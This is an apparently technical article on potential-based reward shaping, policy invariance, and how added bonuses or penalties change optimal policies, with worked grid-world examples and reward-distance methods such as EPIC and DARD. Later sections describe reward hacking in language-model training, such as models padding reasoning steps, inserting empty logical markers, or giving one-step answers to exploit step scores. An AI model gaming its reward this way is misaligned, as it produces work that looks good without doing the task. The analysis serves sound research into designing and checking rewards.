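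Suppose the designer replaces the bonus with a potential that equals 0.5 while the agent holds the key, again without discounting. If the potential drops to 0 only at the goal, the second policy keeps its 0.5 when time runs out and still has a higher return than the first, 0.5 compared with 0.3. If the potential also drops to 0 at the step limit, the second policy loses its 0.5 on the last step, and the returns are 0.3 and 0, as under the base reward.

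Some training programs treat the step limit as an interruption rather than an ending, and add an estimate of the return the agent would have collected from the last state onward. By the identity for action values, shaping lowers this estimate by Φ(s_T). After discounting by γ^T, this reduction cancels the leftover γ^T Φ(s_T). The last state should therefore keep its normal potential in these programs, because setting it to 0 would make the return too low by γ^T Φ(s_T).

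### The learner's own discount factor

The γ in the shaping term must be the same γ that the learning algorithm uses. Designers sometimes leave it out and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward, which seems more natural because the reward then equals the agent's progress.

Omitting γ from the shaping term can change which policy is best. Suppose s₁ in the three-state task has a potential of 4 and the other two states have a potential of 0. With the correct term, entering s₁ adds 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Leaving subtracts 4 one step later, which discounts to 3.6, so the two cancel. Without γ in the term, entering adds 4 and leaving still subtracts only 3.6 after discounting, so each visit to s₁ is worth 0.4 at the moment the agent enters it. A policy that finishes visits s₁ once and has a return of 1.3. A policy that goes back and forth visits s₁ repeatedly and has a return of about 1.63, so it is now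 the best.

Leaving out γ adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the reward at each step. This is small when γ is close to 1 and the potentials are modest, and it can even help. The `near` term in the DoorKey program shown earlier, 0.05 times the reduction in distance, leaves out γ. Its potential is −0.05 times the distance to the goal, so at γ = 0.99 the error is a penalty of 0.0005 per step for each cell of distance, which if anything gives the agent a slight incentive to reach the goal sooner.

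Grześ reaches the same conclusion about γ by writing the choice of a policy as a linear program whose unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each state. With the correct γ, the shaping term reduces to a constant that doesn't depend on these unknowns, so the optimal policy stays the same. If γ is left out and the shaping term is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the term still depends on the unknowns, and whether the optimal policy changes depends on the environment.

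A reward function needs access to γ to use the right value, and the DoorKey function doesn't receive γ as an input. A designer who hardcodes γ as 0.99 in the reward function and later trains with 0.95 has the same problem as one who left γ out.

### Potentials that change or depend on more than the state

Early proofs assumed that the potential of a state never changes. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, removed this assumption. The potential can change while the agent is learning if the shaping term uses its value at the time of each visit:

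F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent is in s and s′. For the sum to telescope, the number that the program subtracts when the agent leaves a state has to match the number it added when the agent arrived. Suppose the agent enters a state with a potential of 0.4, and an update raises the potential to 0.7 before the next step. The program still has to subtract 0.4. If it looks up the potential again and subtracts 0.7, the agent loses 0.3 for reasons unrelated to the task. The same mistake can happen when a language model supplies the potential and gives different scores for the same state on two occasions. Storing the first score and using it twice avoids the problem.

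Potentials that depend on the action need more care. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, review several attempts, starting with a method by Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan in which the potential serves as advice about what to do:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

The sum still telescopes, but it now lowers each action value by Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. Suppose again that moving forward is worth 0.7 and turning left 0.6, and the designer correctly advises moving forward by giving it a potential of 0.3. With shaping, moving forward is worth 0.4 and turning left 0.6, so the correct advice makes the better action look worse. To correct this, the agent must add Φ(s, a) back to its estimates before it chooses an action.

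Mistakes in potential-based shaping can be hard to spot. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method for converting ordinary reward functions into potential-based form, using potentials that depend on actions and vary over time. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues proved that the method preserves the optimal choice only for the first action of a trajectory. Their replacement method gradually reduces the shaping term to zero during training, which preserves the optimal policies but leaves the agent without shaping's help for part of its training.

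The potential can also depend on the past. The designer could turn the DoorKey program's one-time bonus of 0.2 for the key into a potential by setting Φ to 0.2 from the first pickup until the end of the episode and to 0 at the end. The terms cancel as before, because at any moment the past is the same for every action the agent might take next. But the reward may be harder to predict for an agent that cannot tell whether it has already picked up the key.

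Forbes and colleagues extend the theorem to potentials that depend on arbitrary variables, including everything the agent has done in earlier episodes. Many exploration bonuses need this because a state's novelty depends on what the agent has already seen. The proof requires a condition on the end of the episode, and it requires that the original bonus not depend on what the agent does later. The second requirement rules out most rewards for "empowerment", which measure how much the agent's actions influence its future states. In tests on DoorKey and a second grid task, converting exploration bonuses into potential-based form kept agents from settling on a suboptimal policy and sometimes sped up training.

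### Shaping as a starting estimate

Wiewiora showed that for some algorithms, shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as changing the initial value estimates. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of estimated action values. After each step it moves the estimate Q(s, a) part of the way toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward r plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state.

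Consider two such learners. One starts with some table of estimates and receives shaping rewards. The other starts with Φ(s) added to every estimate and receives only the base reward. Given the same experience, the learner with shaping corrects its estimate in proportion to

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The other learner's estimates are higher by the potential of each state, so it corrects them in proportion to

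r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are the same expression in a different order. The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Most rules for choosing actions, including the usual ones for exploring at random, depend only on the differences between the estimates for those actions, so the two learners behave identically under any such rule. Since Q-learning fixes the value of a terminal state at 0, the equivalence also requires a terminal potential of 0.

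This explains why a wrong potential does no lasting harm. With enough experience, the learner corrects a bad starting estimate, though this can take a very long time. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that when an agent has to find a goal and its starting estimates are too low, the time to find it even once can grow exponentially with the size of the task. The time grows only polynomially if the estimates are optimistic and actions have predictable outcomes.

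The equivalence also helps explain why Müller and Kudenko's agent failed to converge from some starting estimates despite having a perfect potential. The potential and the starting estimates are added together, so a poor choice of one can cancel the benefit of a good choice of the other.

The ideal potential would be the optimal value of each state. Klassen points out that the optimal value under the shaped reward would then be 0 everywhere, which would make learning easy. A designer who doesn't know the optimal values can approximate them. Ng and colleagues did this in a grid world where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. They set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a state five cells away gets −6.25.

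In another grid world, the agent has to collect four flags in order and then reach the goal, which makes five subgoals. They used the potential −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal directly. According to Forbes and colleagues, shaping sped up learning on this kind of task.

Wiewiora's proof covers Q-learning, and the note extends it to several related algorithms. PPO, which most of the systems described earlier use, has no table of action values to initialize, so for PPO the equivalence is only a guide to what shaping does. Devlin and Kudenko also proved that a potential that changes during training has no equivalent set of initial action values.

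### What necessity means

According to the necessity result in the lecture notes *4 Inverse RL*, if F is not potential-based, then for some transition probabilities and some base reward R, no optimal policy under R + F is optimal under R.

If the base reward R is always 0, every policy is optimal. Adding F preserves this only if F alone makes all policies equally good. Suppose instead that in some environment F favors one option over another by 0.2. Then a base reward that favors the second option by 0.1 gives the counterexample, because adding F makes the first option better.

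Jenner and colleagues proved a stronger result. Suppose the designer knows that some moves are impossible, for instance because there are walls in certain places and the agent can't teleport. Potential-based terms are still the only shaping terms that are safe in every environment consistent with that knowledge, as long as the remaining moves meet certain conditions.

But a designer usually has one environment and one base reward, and a term that is not potential-based may be harmless there. Suppose the designer of the three-state task adds 0.2 every time the agent steps from s₀ to s₁ and never subtracts it. Finishing then returns 1.1 and going back and forth returns 0.58, so the best policy doesn't change. The bonus would have to exceed about 0.32 to change it. But if the reward for reaching the goal were 0.2 instead of 1, the same bonus would make going back and forth the best policy, by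 0.58 to 0.38. A reward that is not potential-based may therefore leave the optimal policy unchanged, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, so someone has to check the case at hand.

### Other changes that preserve the ranking

For a single, fixed environment, there is an exact answer to the question of which changes preserve the ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if one can get from one to the other by some combination of three changes:

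- potential-based shaping;
- multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant;
- *S′-redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward.

S′-redistribution changes how reward depends on the next state, S′, while keeping the expected reward for each state and action the same. Suppose a robot's attempt to grasp an object succeeds 80% of the time. Adding 1 to the reward for a success and subtracting 4 from the reward for a failure changes the expected reward by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. Every policy's expected return therefore stays the same, although individual episodes may have quite different returns. S′-redistribution also includes any change to the reward for a transition that can never happen.

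For a shaping term, the result means that R + F ranks policies as R does exactly when

F = (c − 1)R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + Z

where c is a positive constant and Z has an expected value of 0 for every action in every state. In DoorKey each action has only one possible outcome, so Z has to be 0 for every move that can occur. Apart from rescaling the base reward, potential-based shaping is then the only option. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use this result to compare rewards, by first mapping all those that differ only by shaping and redistribution to a single representative, a step called canonicalisation.

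Redistribution is safe only if the probabilities stay the same. If the robot's success rate drops to 70% when it moves from the simulator to a real workshop, the same redistribution lowers the expected reward of every attempt by 0.5. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that wherever the two environments differ, a redistribution that is neutral in the first can produce any expected reward in the second. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because its terms cancel along every path, regardless of the path's probability.

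If only the optimal policies have to stay the same, many more changes are possible. By another theorem of Skalse and Abate, a new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as R if and only if one can assign each state a number ψ(s) such that, for every action,

expected value of [R₂ + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s)

with equality for exactly those actions that are optimal under R. Here ψ(s) is the optimal value of the state under the new reward. The optimal actions have to reach it, and all other actions have to fall short, but it doesn't matter by how much.

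That freedom is enough to reorder the suboptimal policies. In the three-state task, going back and forth returns −0.47, and staying in s₀ forever returns −1. An extra penalty of 1 for choosing "stay" in s₁ lowers the return for going back and forth to about −5.21, which makes it the worse of the two. Finishing still returns 0.9 and remains optimal.

A reward of 0 for every optimal action and −1 for every other action would meet the condition on optimal policies, and it would be about as easy to learn from as a reward can be. But the designer would have to know the optimal actions to write it. Potential-based shaping doesn't require this knowledge, because any guess about progress can serve as a potential.

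## How generated terms change the optimal policy

Language models usually write bonuses and penalties rather than potentials. The functions in Wang and colleagues' experiments ignore the discount factor and sometimes include penalties for standing still, so the theorem doesn't cover them. For a particular task, a short calculation often shows whether such a term changes the optimal policy, by comparing the most an agent can earn by finishing with the most it can earn by doing something else.

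The table gives the result for the common types of term, with γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the goal. The agent is one step from the goal in every row except the last. The bonus has size b and the penalty has size c.

| Added term | Most the agent can collect without finishing | When finishing stops being best |
|---|---|---|
| b for every step | b/(1 − γ), or 100b | b above 0.010 |
| b for an event the agent can repeat every k steps | b/(1 − γ^k) | b above 0.020 for k = 2, or 0.10 for k = 10 |
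| b for each step toward the goal, nothing for a step away | b/(1 − γ²), or 50b | b above 0.021 |
| b once | b | Never, if the agent can still reach the goal afterwards |
| Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ = 0 at the start and the goal | The highest Φ | Φ above 1 next to the goal |
| −c for every step | −c, by ending the episode at once | c above 0.048, if the goal is 20 steps away |

### Bonuses the agent can collect repeatedly

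Suppose every step earns a bonus b, and reaching the goal earns an additional 1. An agent next to the goal can finish and receive 1 + b, or it can keep moving forever and receive b + γb + γ²b + …, or b/(1 − γ). Moving forever is better when b exceeds (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.0101 at γ = 0.99. This threshold is the same at any distance from the goal, because the agent collects the same bonuses on the way there whether or not it finishes.

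*Reasoning without Regret* (2025), a paper on dense rewards for reasoning, gives almost the same condition. The reward per step must stay below (1 − γ)(V* − ε), where V* is the value at the target and ε is the shortfall the designer will accept.

The break-even point depends heavily on the discount factor, falling from about 0.11 at γ = 0.9 to 0.001 at γ = 0.999. A bonus of 0.005 per step is safe at γ = 0.99 but unsafe at γ = 0.999. The problem also arises only if finishing the task ends the episode. In a task that never ends, a bonus for every step adds the same b/(1 − γ) to the return of every policy, so the optimal policy doesn't change.

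Bonuses for events can be much worse, because designers tend to make them larger. In DoorKey, an agent can drop the key and pick it up again in two steps. If each pickup earned 0.2, repeating this forever would be worth 0.2/(1 − 0.99²), or about 10, ten times the reward for reaching the goal. The `memory` variable in the DoorKey program shown earlier prevents this. If each repetition took 100 steps instead of two, the total would be only about 0.32.

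An agent can also collect a bonus repeatedly if the reward function pays it for approaching the goal but doesn't penalize it for retreating, as happened with the bicycle. If the agent can reverse direction in one action, it earns the bonus every second step. A MiniGrid agent needs six actions per bonus because it has to turn twice, step away, turn twice again and step back. This raises the break-even point from 0.021 to about 0.066. The safe size of a bonus therefore depends on details of the agent's controls that a task description may not include.

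Besides penalizing retreat, a designer can reward the agent only when it exceeds its previous best. In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, the model revised its DoorKey reward to give a bonus whenever the agent's horizontal position exceeded its previous maximum. The agent can collect this bonus at most once per column of the grid.

### The agent that walked in circles

The 0.02 that the DoorKey function gave for every forward action was well above the break-even point of 0.0101. Wang and colleagues trained at γ = 0.99, so an endless series of forward actions would be worth 0.02/0.01 = 2, while the goal gives at most 1. With discounting, an agent needs 69 consecutive forward actions to collect 1, instead of 50.

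An agent that walks in circles earns less than 2 because it also has to turn, and turns earn nothing. The tightest circle passes through four cells and alternates forward steps with turns, so it is worth only about 1.0. A wider circle is worth more. In an empty room three cells wide and six cells long, for example, walking around the edge takes 14 forward steps and four turns, and repeating this forever is worth about 1.57.

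An agent that finishes the task also earns some of the bonus. Suppose it can solve the task in 20 actions, 12 of them forward, and the step limit is 640. The reward at the goal is then 0.97, which discounting reduces to 0.80, and the forward steps add about 0.22. The total of 1.02 is slightly more than the value of the tightest circle and much less than that of the wide one. The generated term therefore changed the optimal policy, at least in episodes where the agent has room for a wide circle.

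The circling agent accumulated a high reward while it failed, which indicates that the optimal policy had changed. Its success rate of about 5% would not have been enough to show this, because agents trained on the goal reward alone succeeded only 2.3% of the time, and nothing had changed their optimal policy.

Another function from the same experiments gave 0.01 per step for holding the key, which is almost exactly the break-even point. The optimal policy then depends on when the bonus ends. If it lasts until the agent reaches the goal, an agent that arrives next to the goal after 20 steps can get about 0.98 by finishing or 1.00 by standing there with the key forever. If the bonus ends when the door opens, finishing is better, because the function also gave 0.25 for opening the door and the goal is then only a few steps away.

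This function also subtracted 0.02 per step during the last fifth of an unfinished episode, apparently to discourage delay. With a limit of 640 steps, that penalty starts after step 512. Discounted to the start of the episode, the whole penalty totals less than 0.01, so it does almost nothing to offset the bonus for waiting.

After 500 episodes of training on this function, the agent succeeded 29% of the time. The model then removed the holding bonus and added the bonus for new maximum positions, and the success rate rose to 67% in the next trial. Because the model made both changes at once, the improvement doesn't show how much harm the holding bonus did.

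### One-time bonuses and undiscounted progress

A one-time bonus can also change the optimal policy, but the resulting loss of base return is limited. Suppose the added bonuses can total at most B in an episode, and the best policy under the base reward already collects F of that. A policy that is best under the combined reward can then give up at most B − F of the base return, because if it gave up more, the first policy would score higher on the combined reward.

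The DoorKey program gives two bonuses, 0.2 for the key and 0.3 for the door. If the best policy picks up the key on its fifth step and opens the door on its twelfth, discounting reduces their total from 0.5 to about 0.46. The bonuses can therefore reduce the base return by at most 0.04. The agent has to pick up the key and open the door anyway, so the bonuses can only make it do so a little sooner than is ideal.

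Bonuses that lie off the agent's route to the goal have more effect. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1 from where the agent stands, and a bonus of 0.2 lies off the route. The agent gains by collecting the bonus if the detour takes at most nine steps each way. The optimal policy then changes to include the detour, but it still reaches the goal later. A one-time bonus stops the agent from finishing only if collecting it makes the goal unreachable, or nearly so.

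The (1 − γ)Φ(s′) term left over in an undiscounted difference in progress acts as a per-step bonus whose size depends on the state. If an agent waits forever in a state with potential Φ, the discounted sum of these bonuses is exactly Φ.

Whether this matters depends on the scale of the potential. If the potential is 0.5 once the door is open and returns to 0 at the goal, the last step gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and waiting gives 0, so the agent finishes. If a language model instead scores progress from 0 to 10, the last step gives 1 − 10 = −9, and the best policy is to wait next to the goal forever. With the correct γ in the term, waiting there would give −0.1 per step, or −10 in total, so finishing at −9 would again be better by 1.

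### Penalties for time and for standing still

A penalty for each step encourages the agent to finish quickly. The penalty is safe in DoorKey because only reaching the goal or the step limit ends the episode. In LavaGap, another MiniGrid task, stepping into lava also ends the episode, so the agent can avoid further penalties by dying.

If the goal is 20 steps away, the penalty has to exceed 0.048 per step before stepping into the lava immediately becomes the best policy. A much smaller penalty can still mislead an untrained agent. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, an agent that wanders for 300 steps loses about 0.95, while one that steps into the lava immediately loses only 0.01. The agent may therefore learn to die early before it has found the goal, even though reaching the goal is still the best policy.

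On LavaGap, agents succeeded in 64.4% of episodes without shaping and in 38.2% with rewards that the model wrote in a single attempt. Wang and colleagues do not trace this drop to a particular term, and the results varied a lot between runs, so penalties are only one possible cause.

A penalty for standing still can't change the best behavior if some optimal policy never incurs it, because that policy keeps its full return and no other policy gains anything. One of the refined DoorKey functions penalized the agent after 60 steps without movement, and no good DoorKey policy needs to stand still for that long.

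Other tasks require waiting. *A Reminder of its Brittleness* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2023) studies agents rewarded for following written instructions in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. In one room, the instructions tell the player to wait until a laser gate switches off. A penalty for standing still would lower the agent's reward for playing correctly there.

### A changed optimum or slower learning

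Huang and colleagues' main result is an early example of a reward that hinders learning without changing the optimal policy. They studied what happens when a reward for following instructions is also given for behavior that only partly matches them. They trained a model on 5,000 annotated clips of the game to judge whether the agent was following an instruction. They also wrote simulated versions of the model by hand, whose errors they could control exactly.

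The agents in the table below all learned with PPO and a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. The learning score averages an agent's successes over all of training, so it is higher if the agent succeeds early and often.

| Reward for following instructions | Learning score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Simulated, full matches only | 0.608 | 100% |
| Simulated, half reward for partial matches | 0.183 | 73.3% |
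| Simulated, partial matches in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |
| Learned from annotated clips | 0.069 | 16.7% |

Huang and colleagues chose the simulated rewards so that a partial match would always earn less in total than a full match. In theory, the agents should therefore have learned to finish eventually, but many did not. When order didn't matter, the agent kept going to the door, as the last instruction said, without first fetching the key that opens it.

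This may be because, in their analysis, the part of each update that pushes the agent toward success is proportional to the average return of successful behavior minus that of partly matching behavior. If success returns 1 and a partial match returns 0.5, this push is half as strong as it would be if partial matches earned nothing.

Language-based rewards can also help. PPO without the bonus for unfamiliar states failed in every room, and adding the accurate simulated reward made it succeed in all of them. In the easiest room, agents with instruction rewards learned faster than those without. The harm came from errors in the reward, and it occurred in a game where a good exploration method already worked.

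A low success rate looks the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires other observations. The most direct test is to take a policy known to finish, perhaps one scripted by hand, and compare its return under the combined reward with the trained agent's. In the circling example, the comparison would have been between about 1.02 and 1.57. If the trained agent's return is higher, finishing in that way is not optimal under the reward. If the scripted policy's return is higher, the agent hasn't found the better behavior. The comparison has to use the discount factor from training, because leaving out discounting can reverse the result.

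Another useful test is to start training from a policy that already succeeds. If the reward only makes success hard to discover, training should not lower this policy's success rate. If the reward favors something else, the combined return should rise as the success rate falls. Training can also damage a good policy by accident, for instance through overly large updates, but then the combined return should fall too.

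### The same problems when training language models

Reinforcement learning can also train the language models themselves. The state is then the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next word fragment or reasoning step, and the episode is one complete response. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) reports that nearly all such training uses γ = 1. A per-step bonus therefore never shrinks, and only the maximum response length limits its total. If a correct answer earns 1 and each reasoning step earns 0.05, more than 20 extra steps earn more than a correct answer.

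A response can also look like good work when it is not. Yang and colleagues warn that dense rewards may teach a model to insert transition words and logical markers that do not improve its reasoning.

Yi and Song (2026), in *HARNESSMDP*, prove a general version of this point for agents built around a language model. Their "harness", the program that controls the agent, chooses at each step whether to observe, retrieve information, call a tool, or draft, check, revise or submit its work. They extend the theorem on potential-based terms to this setting and prove that for some tasks a bonus for a particular action changes which choices are best.

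Suppose submitting a draft immediately gives a quality of 0.80, while checking it first uses part of the budget and lowers the quality to 0.75. Any bonus above 0.05 for checking then makes checking first optimal, even though the result is worse.

The bonus in this proof is hypothetical. Yi and Song trained their controller only on the quality of the final result, yet it learned to check in 17.2% of its attempts on a set of customer-service tasks, up from none before training. Its average score on those tasks rose by 18.2 percentage points. Forcing the original controller to check every time raised the score by 0.1 points. This shows that more checking was not valuable by itself on these tasks, though the experiment doesn't test a bonus for checking.

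Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran into a related problem in *COBALT* while training models to write and revise programs. In preliminary experiments, a dense reward equal to the fraction of tests passed led models to keep writing partly correct programs. The researchers replaced it with a hand-designed, staged reward that gives a program 1 if it passes every test, 0.2 if it passes at least half but not all, 0 if it passes some but fewer than half, and −0.1 if it passes none.

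A perfect program is best under either reward, but a model often can't be sure of writing one, which may explain why the fraction of passed tests caused trouble. Suppose a model can choose between a simple method that always passes 70% of the tests and a harder one that passes all of them half the time and none otherwise. Under the fraction of passed tests, the simple method has the higher expected reward (0.7 against 0.5), so the model's optimal policy never solves the problem. Under the staged reward, the harder method has the higher expected reward (0.45 against 0.2). Chen and colleagues give no figures for the preliminary experiments, so slow learning could also be the explanation.

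Their final reward has other added terms, including a bonus of up to 0.1 for long reasoning that contains certain keywords. This rewards an action pattern, but they cap the total reward at 1. A fully correct program in a valid format reaches the cap without the bonus, and an incorrect one stays below 0.4 even with every bonus. So the keywords cannot make a wrong program score higher than a right one, although they can affect which of two wrong programs scores higher.

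In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied rewards for individual steps of a mathematical solution. They trained a *process reward model*, a network that scores each step, on steps that people had labeled as correct or incorrect, so nobody wrote the rewards by hand. The usual method adds up the scores.

In one example from their training runs, a response had three steps that discussed how to approach the problem, followed by six that tried to solve it, four of which were wrong. The nine scores were 0.97, 0.75, 0.99, 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32, which add up to 2.54. If the model had stopped after the first three steps, it would have received 2.71. Training on the sum therefore made the discussion more likely and most of the solution less likely, and the model learned to discuss problems without solving them.

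A correct nine-step solution would probably have scored higher than either, perhaps around 8. But the sum doesn't limit the model to three discussion steps. Twelve at 0.9 each would score 10.8, so the best policy under the sum can be to keep adding discussion steps.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum, so a response's value is the score of its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one receives this minimum as its return, and later steps receive 0. In practice, they use a smooth approximation that gives more weight to low scores. In the example, this made all nine steps less likely, the first wrong step most of all.

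With the minimum, an extra step can never raise the score, so padding no longer helps. But the minimum favors short responses, because fewer steps mean fewer chances of a low score. In the example, three steps of discussion would still score 0.75, far above the full response's −0.70. The reward hacking that Cheng and colleagues observed included responses with only one step or none. They changed how they compare responses with each other to prevent the one-step kind. They got their best results by also rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of the problems, which raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 49.3% with step scores alone to 53.3%.

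The training records in *Logs of PURE* also help distinguish a changed optimum from slow learning. The base model averaged 39.5 before this training. With summed step scores, all the measurements changed abruptly at step 30, and the average was down to about 30 by step 80. Slow learning can't explain a fall below the starting point. An accidental collapse could explain the lower average, but the reward from the step scores had risen by step 300.

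## Comparing reward functions before training

Showing that a bonus changes the optimal policy, as it did for the agent that walked in circles, requires first thinking of a behavior that exploits the bonus. Other tests run the reward function on single steps or short paths to check whether the added term F is potential-based, or how far it is from being so. These tests don't require a trained policy or a guess about which behavior would exploit the bonus.

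### The loop test

Suppose an agent leaves state s and comes back to it after n steps. If F is potential-based, the telescoping sum leaves

discounted sum of F around the loop = γ^n Φ(s) − Φ(s) = (γ^n − 1)Φ(s)

Dividing the sum by γ^n − 1 therefore gives Φ(s). A state has only one potential, so if two loops through s give different values, F is not potential-based.

The DoorKey function that gave 0.02 for every forward step fails this test because two loops that don't involve the goal, the key or the door imply different values of Φ(s) for the same state. An agent that turns left four times returns to s with no reward, which implies Φ(s) = 0. An agent that walks around a square of four cells takes eight steps, alternating forward steps with turns. At γ = 0.99 its discounted reward is 0.0776. Since γ⁸ − 1 is −0.0773, this implies Φ(s) = −1.005.

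Harmless terms can also fail, such as the `near` term in the DoorKey program, which leaves out γ. If the agent moves away from the goal, turns around, moves back and turns around again, the six actions imply a potential of 0.025, while turning on the spot implies a potential of 0.

Checking only loops can also miss a problem. A bonus of 0.02 for every step, whatever the agent does, implies Φ(s) = −2 for every loop of any length, so it passes the test. This result is correct if the task never ends. If the task ends at the goal, however, the potential there must be 0, so the discounted sum along any path from s to the goal must equal −Φ(s). The last step before the goal earns 0.02, which implies that the state before the goal has a potential of −0.02 instead of −2. The test therefore has to include paths to each kind of ending.

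One-time bonuses need a different comparison, because the agent can never return to a state in which it has not yet received the bonus. Jenner and colleagues show that a potential-based term has the same discounted sum along any two paths with the same start, end and length. Suppose two paths from the same start end in the same cell with the key after 15 steps, but the agent picks up the key on the fifth step of one and the tenth step of the other. A bonus of 0.2 for the key has a discounted value of 0.192 on the first path and 0.183 on the second, so it is not potential-based either.

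The necessity result implies that a term that fails changes the optimal policies in some case, though not necessarily in the designer's. The version Jenner and colleagues proved requires that whenever two different states can follow a state s, different actions can lead to them. DoorKey meets this condition because each action has only one outcome.

### Fitting a potential

The loop test gives a yes or no, and someone has to pick the loops. A more systematic method is to collect many steps and search for the potential that comes closest to reproducing F. The search minimizes the sum, over all sampled steps, of

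[F − (γΦ(s′) − Φ(s))]²

with Φ fixed at 0 wherever the episode ends. The difference that remains on each step, the residual, is the part of F that this potential can't account for.

We can do this by hand for the three-state task from earlier. "Forward" leads from s₀ to s₁ and from s₁ to the end state s₂, "stay" always leads to s₀, and γ is 0.9. The earlier bonus of 0.2 for every step from s₀ to s₁ fails the loop test, because staying in s₀ implies Φ(s₀) = 0, while going to s₁ and back implies Φ(s₀) = −1.05. If the sample contains each of the four possible steps once, the best fit is Φ(s₀) = −0.127 and Φ(s₁) = −0.017.

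| Step | Bonus | Closest potential-based term | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ to s₁ | 0.200 | 0.111 | 0.089 |
| s₁ to s₀ | 0 | −0.097 | 0.097 |
| s₀ to s₀ | 0 | 0.013 | −0.013 |
| s₁ to s₂ | 0 | 0.017 | −0.017 |

Measured by sum of squares, 44% of the bonus remains, nearly all of it on the two steps of the round trip. The residual therefore correctly identifies the problem behavior, going back and forth, but not which line of code to change, since only one of the two steps earns a bonus. If the function also subtracted 0.222 for every step out of s₁, the potential Φ(s₁) = 0.222 would fit exactly and the residual would be 0.

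Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, use a similar fit to make rewards readable. They choose the potential that brings the reward as close to zero as possible across the sample and plot the reward that remains. On a 10×10 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, they added several shaping terms, including a random one that made the reward unrecognizable. In each case, the fit recovered a reward close to the original.

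Rewards learned from preference comparisons still looked noisy after the fit. The same fit gave clean results on shaped versions of the true reward in mountain car, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, so the noise probably came from a real error in the learned reward rather than from the fit.

That control matters because a search for the best potential can fail. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) tested a fitting-based distance, scaled from 0 to 1, on a task in which a point moves along a line. The distance between two rewards that differed only by shaping should have been 0, but the method gave 0.58. The full set of comparisons for this simple task took 31 hours.

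The residual can also be too small. If the sample from the three-state task contains only a successful run, from s₀ to s₁ to s₂, then Φ(s₀) = −0.2 and Φ(s₁) = 0 fit the bonus perfectly, so the residual is zero and the problem goes undetected. The fit can reveal a problem only if the sample contains loops or several routes between the same states.

### EPIC and DARD

Gleave and colleagues replaced the search with a formula. Their method, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison or EPIC, converts every reward into a canonical form, which is the same for all rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping:

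C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here s, a and s′ are the state, action and next state of the step being evaluated. S and S′ are states drawn independently, A is a random action, and E is the average over all three. If shaping raises the potential of s by 1, it lowers R(s, a, s′) by 1 but raises −R(s, A, S′) by 1, so the changes cancel. The potential of s′ likewise cancels against γR(s′, A, S′), and the last term removes any constant.

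The EPIC distance between two rewards is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between their canonical forms over a sample of steps. It is 0 for rewards that differ only in shaping and scale, 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. In the task where a point moves along a line, the distance between equivalent rewards was less than 0.001.

Gleave and colleagues also proved that the distance limits regret, the return lost by one reward when another reward chooses the policy. If an agent follows the optimal policy for R_B, its regret under R_A is at most

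16K‖R_A‖ · D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R_A‖ measures the size of the rewards in R_A. K is at least 1 and grows if the optimal policies often take steps that are rare in the sample. At γ = 0.99 the constant in front is 1,600K, which makes the bound loose, since no return at that discount factor can exceed 100 times the largest reward.

EPIC draws states independently, so it computes rewards for steps that can never happen, such as a robot teleporting across a room. This keeps the distance valid if the dynamics change, but a learned reward can be meaningless on steps unlike any in its training data. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022), one test reward matched a shaped version of the true reward on every possible step and returned random noise on impossible ones. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.64, nearly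 that of an unrelated reward, although agents trained on it did as well as those trained on the shaped reward without noise.

Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, draws next states from a model of the environment:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Here S′ is a state that could follow s, and S″ is one that could follow s′. DARD gave the noisy reward a distance of 0.

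The difference also affected how EPIC and DARD ranked learned rewards. Wulfe and colleagues compared two rewards learned by different methods on Reacher, a simulated arm that has to touch a target. Agents trained on one earned an average of 82.3 by the true reward, and agents trained on the other earned 32.8. EPIC put the worse reward slightly closer to the true one (0.165 against 0.182), while DARD put the better one closer (0.050 against 0.064). Replacing the simulator with a learned model of the dynamics hardly changed the DARD distances on Reacher. But DARD works poorly when all the steps available from a state have nearly the same reward, as with a smooth distance penalty and short time steps, because small errors in the reward then dominate the comparison.

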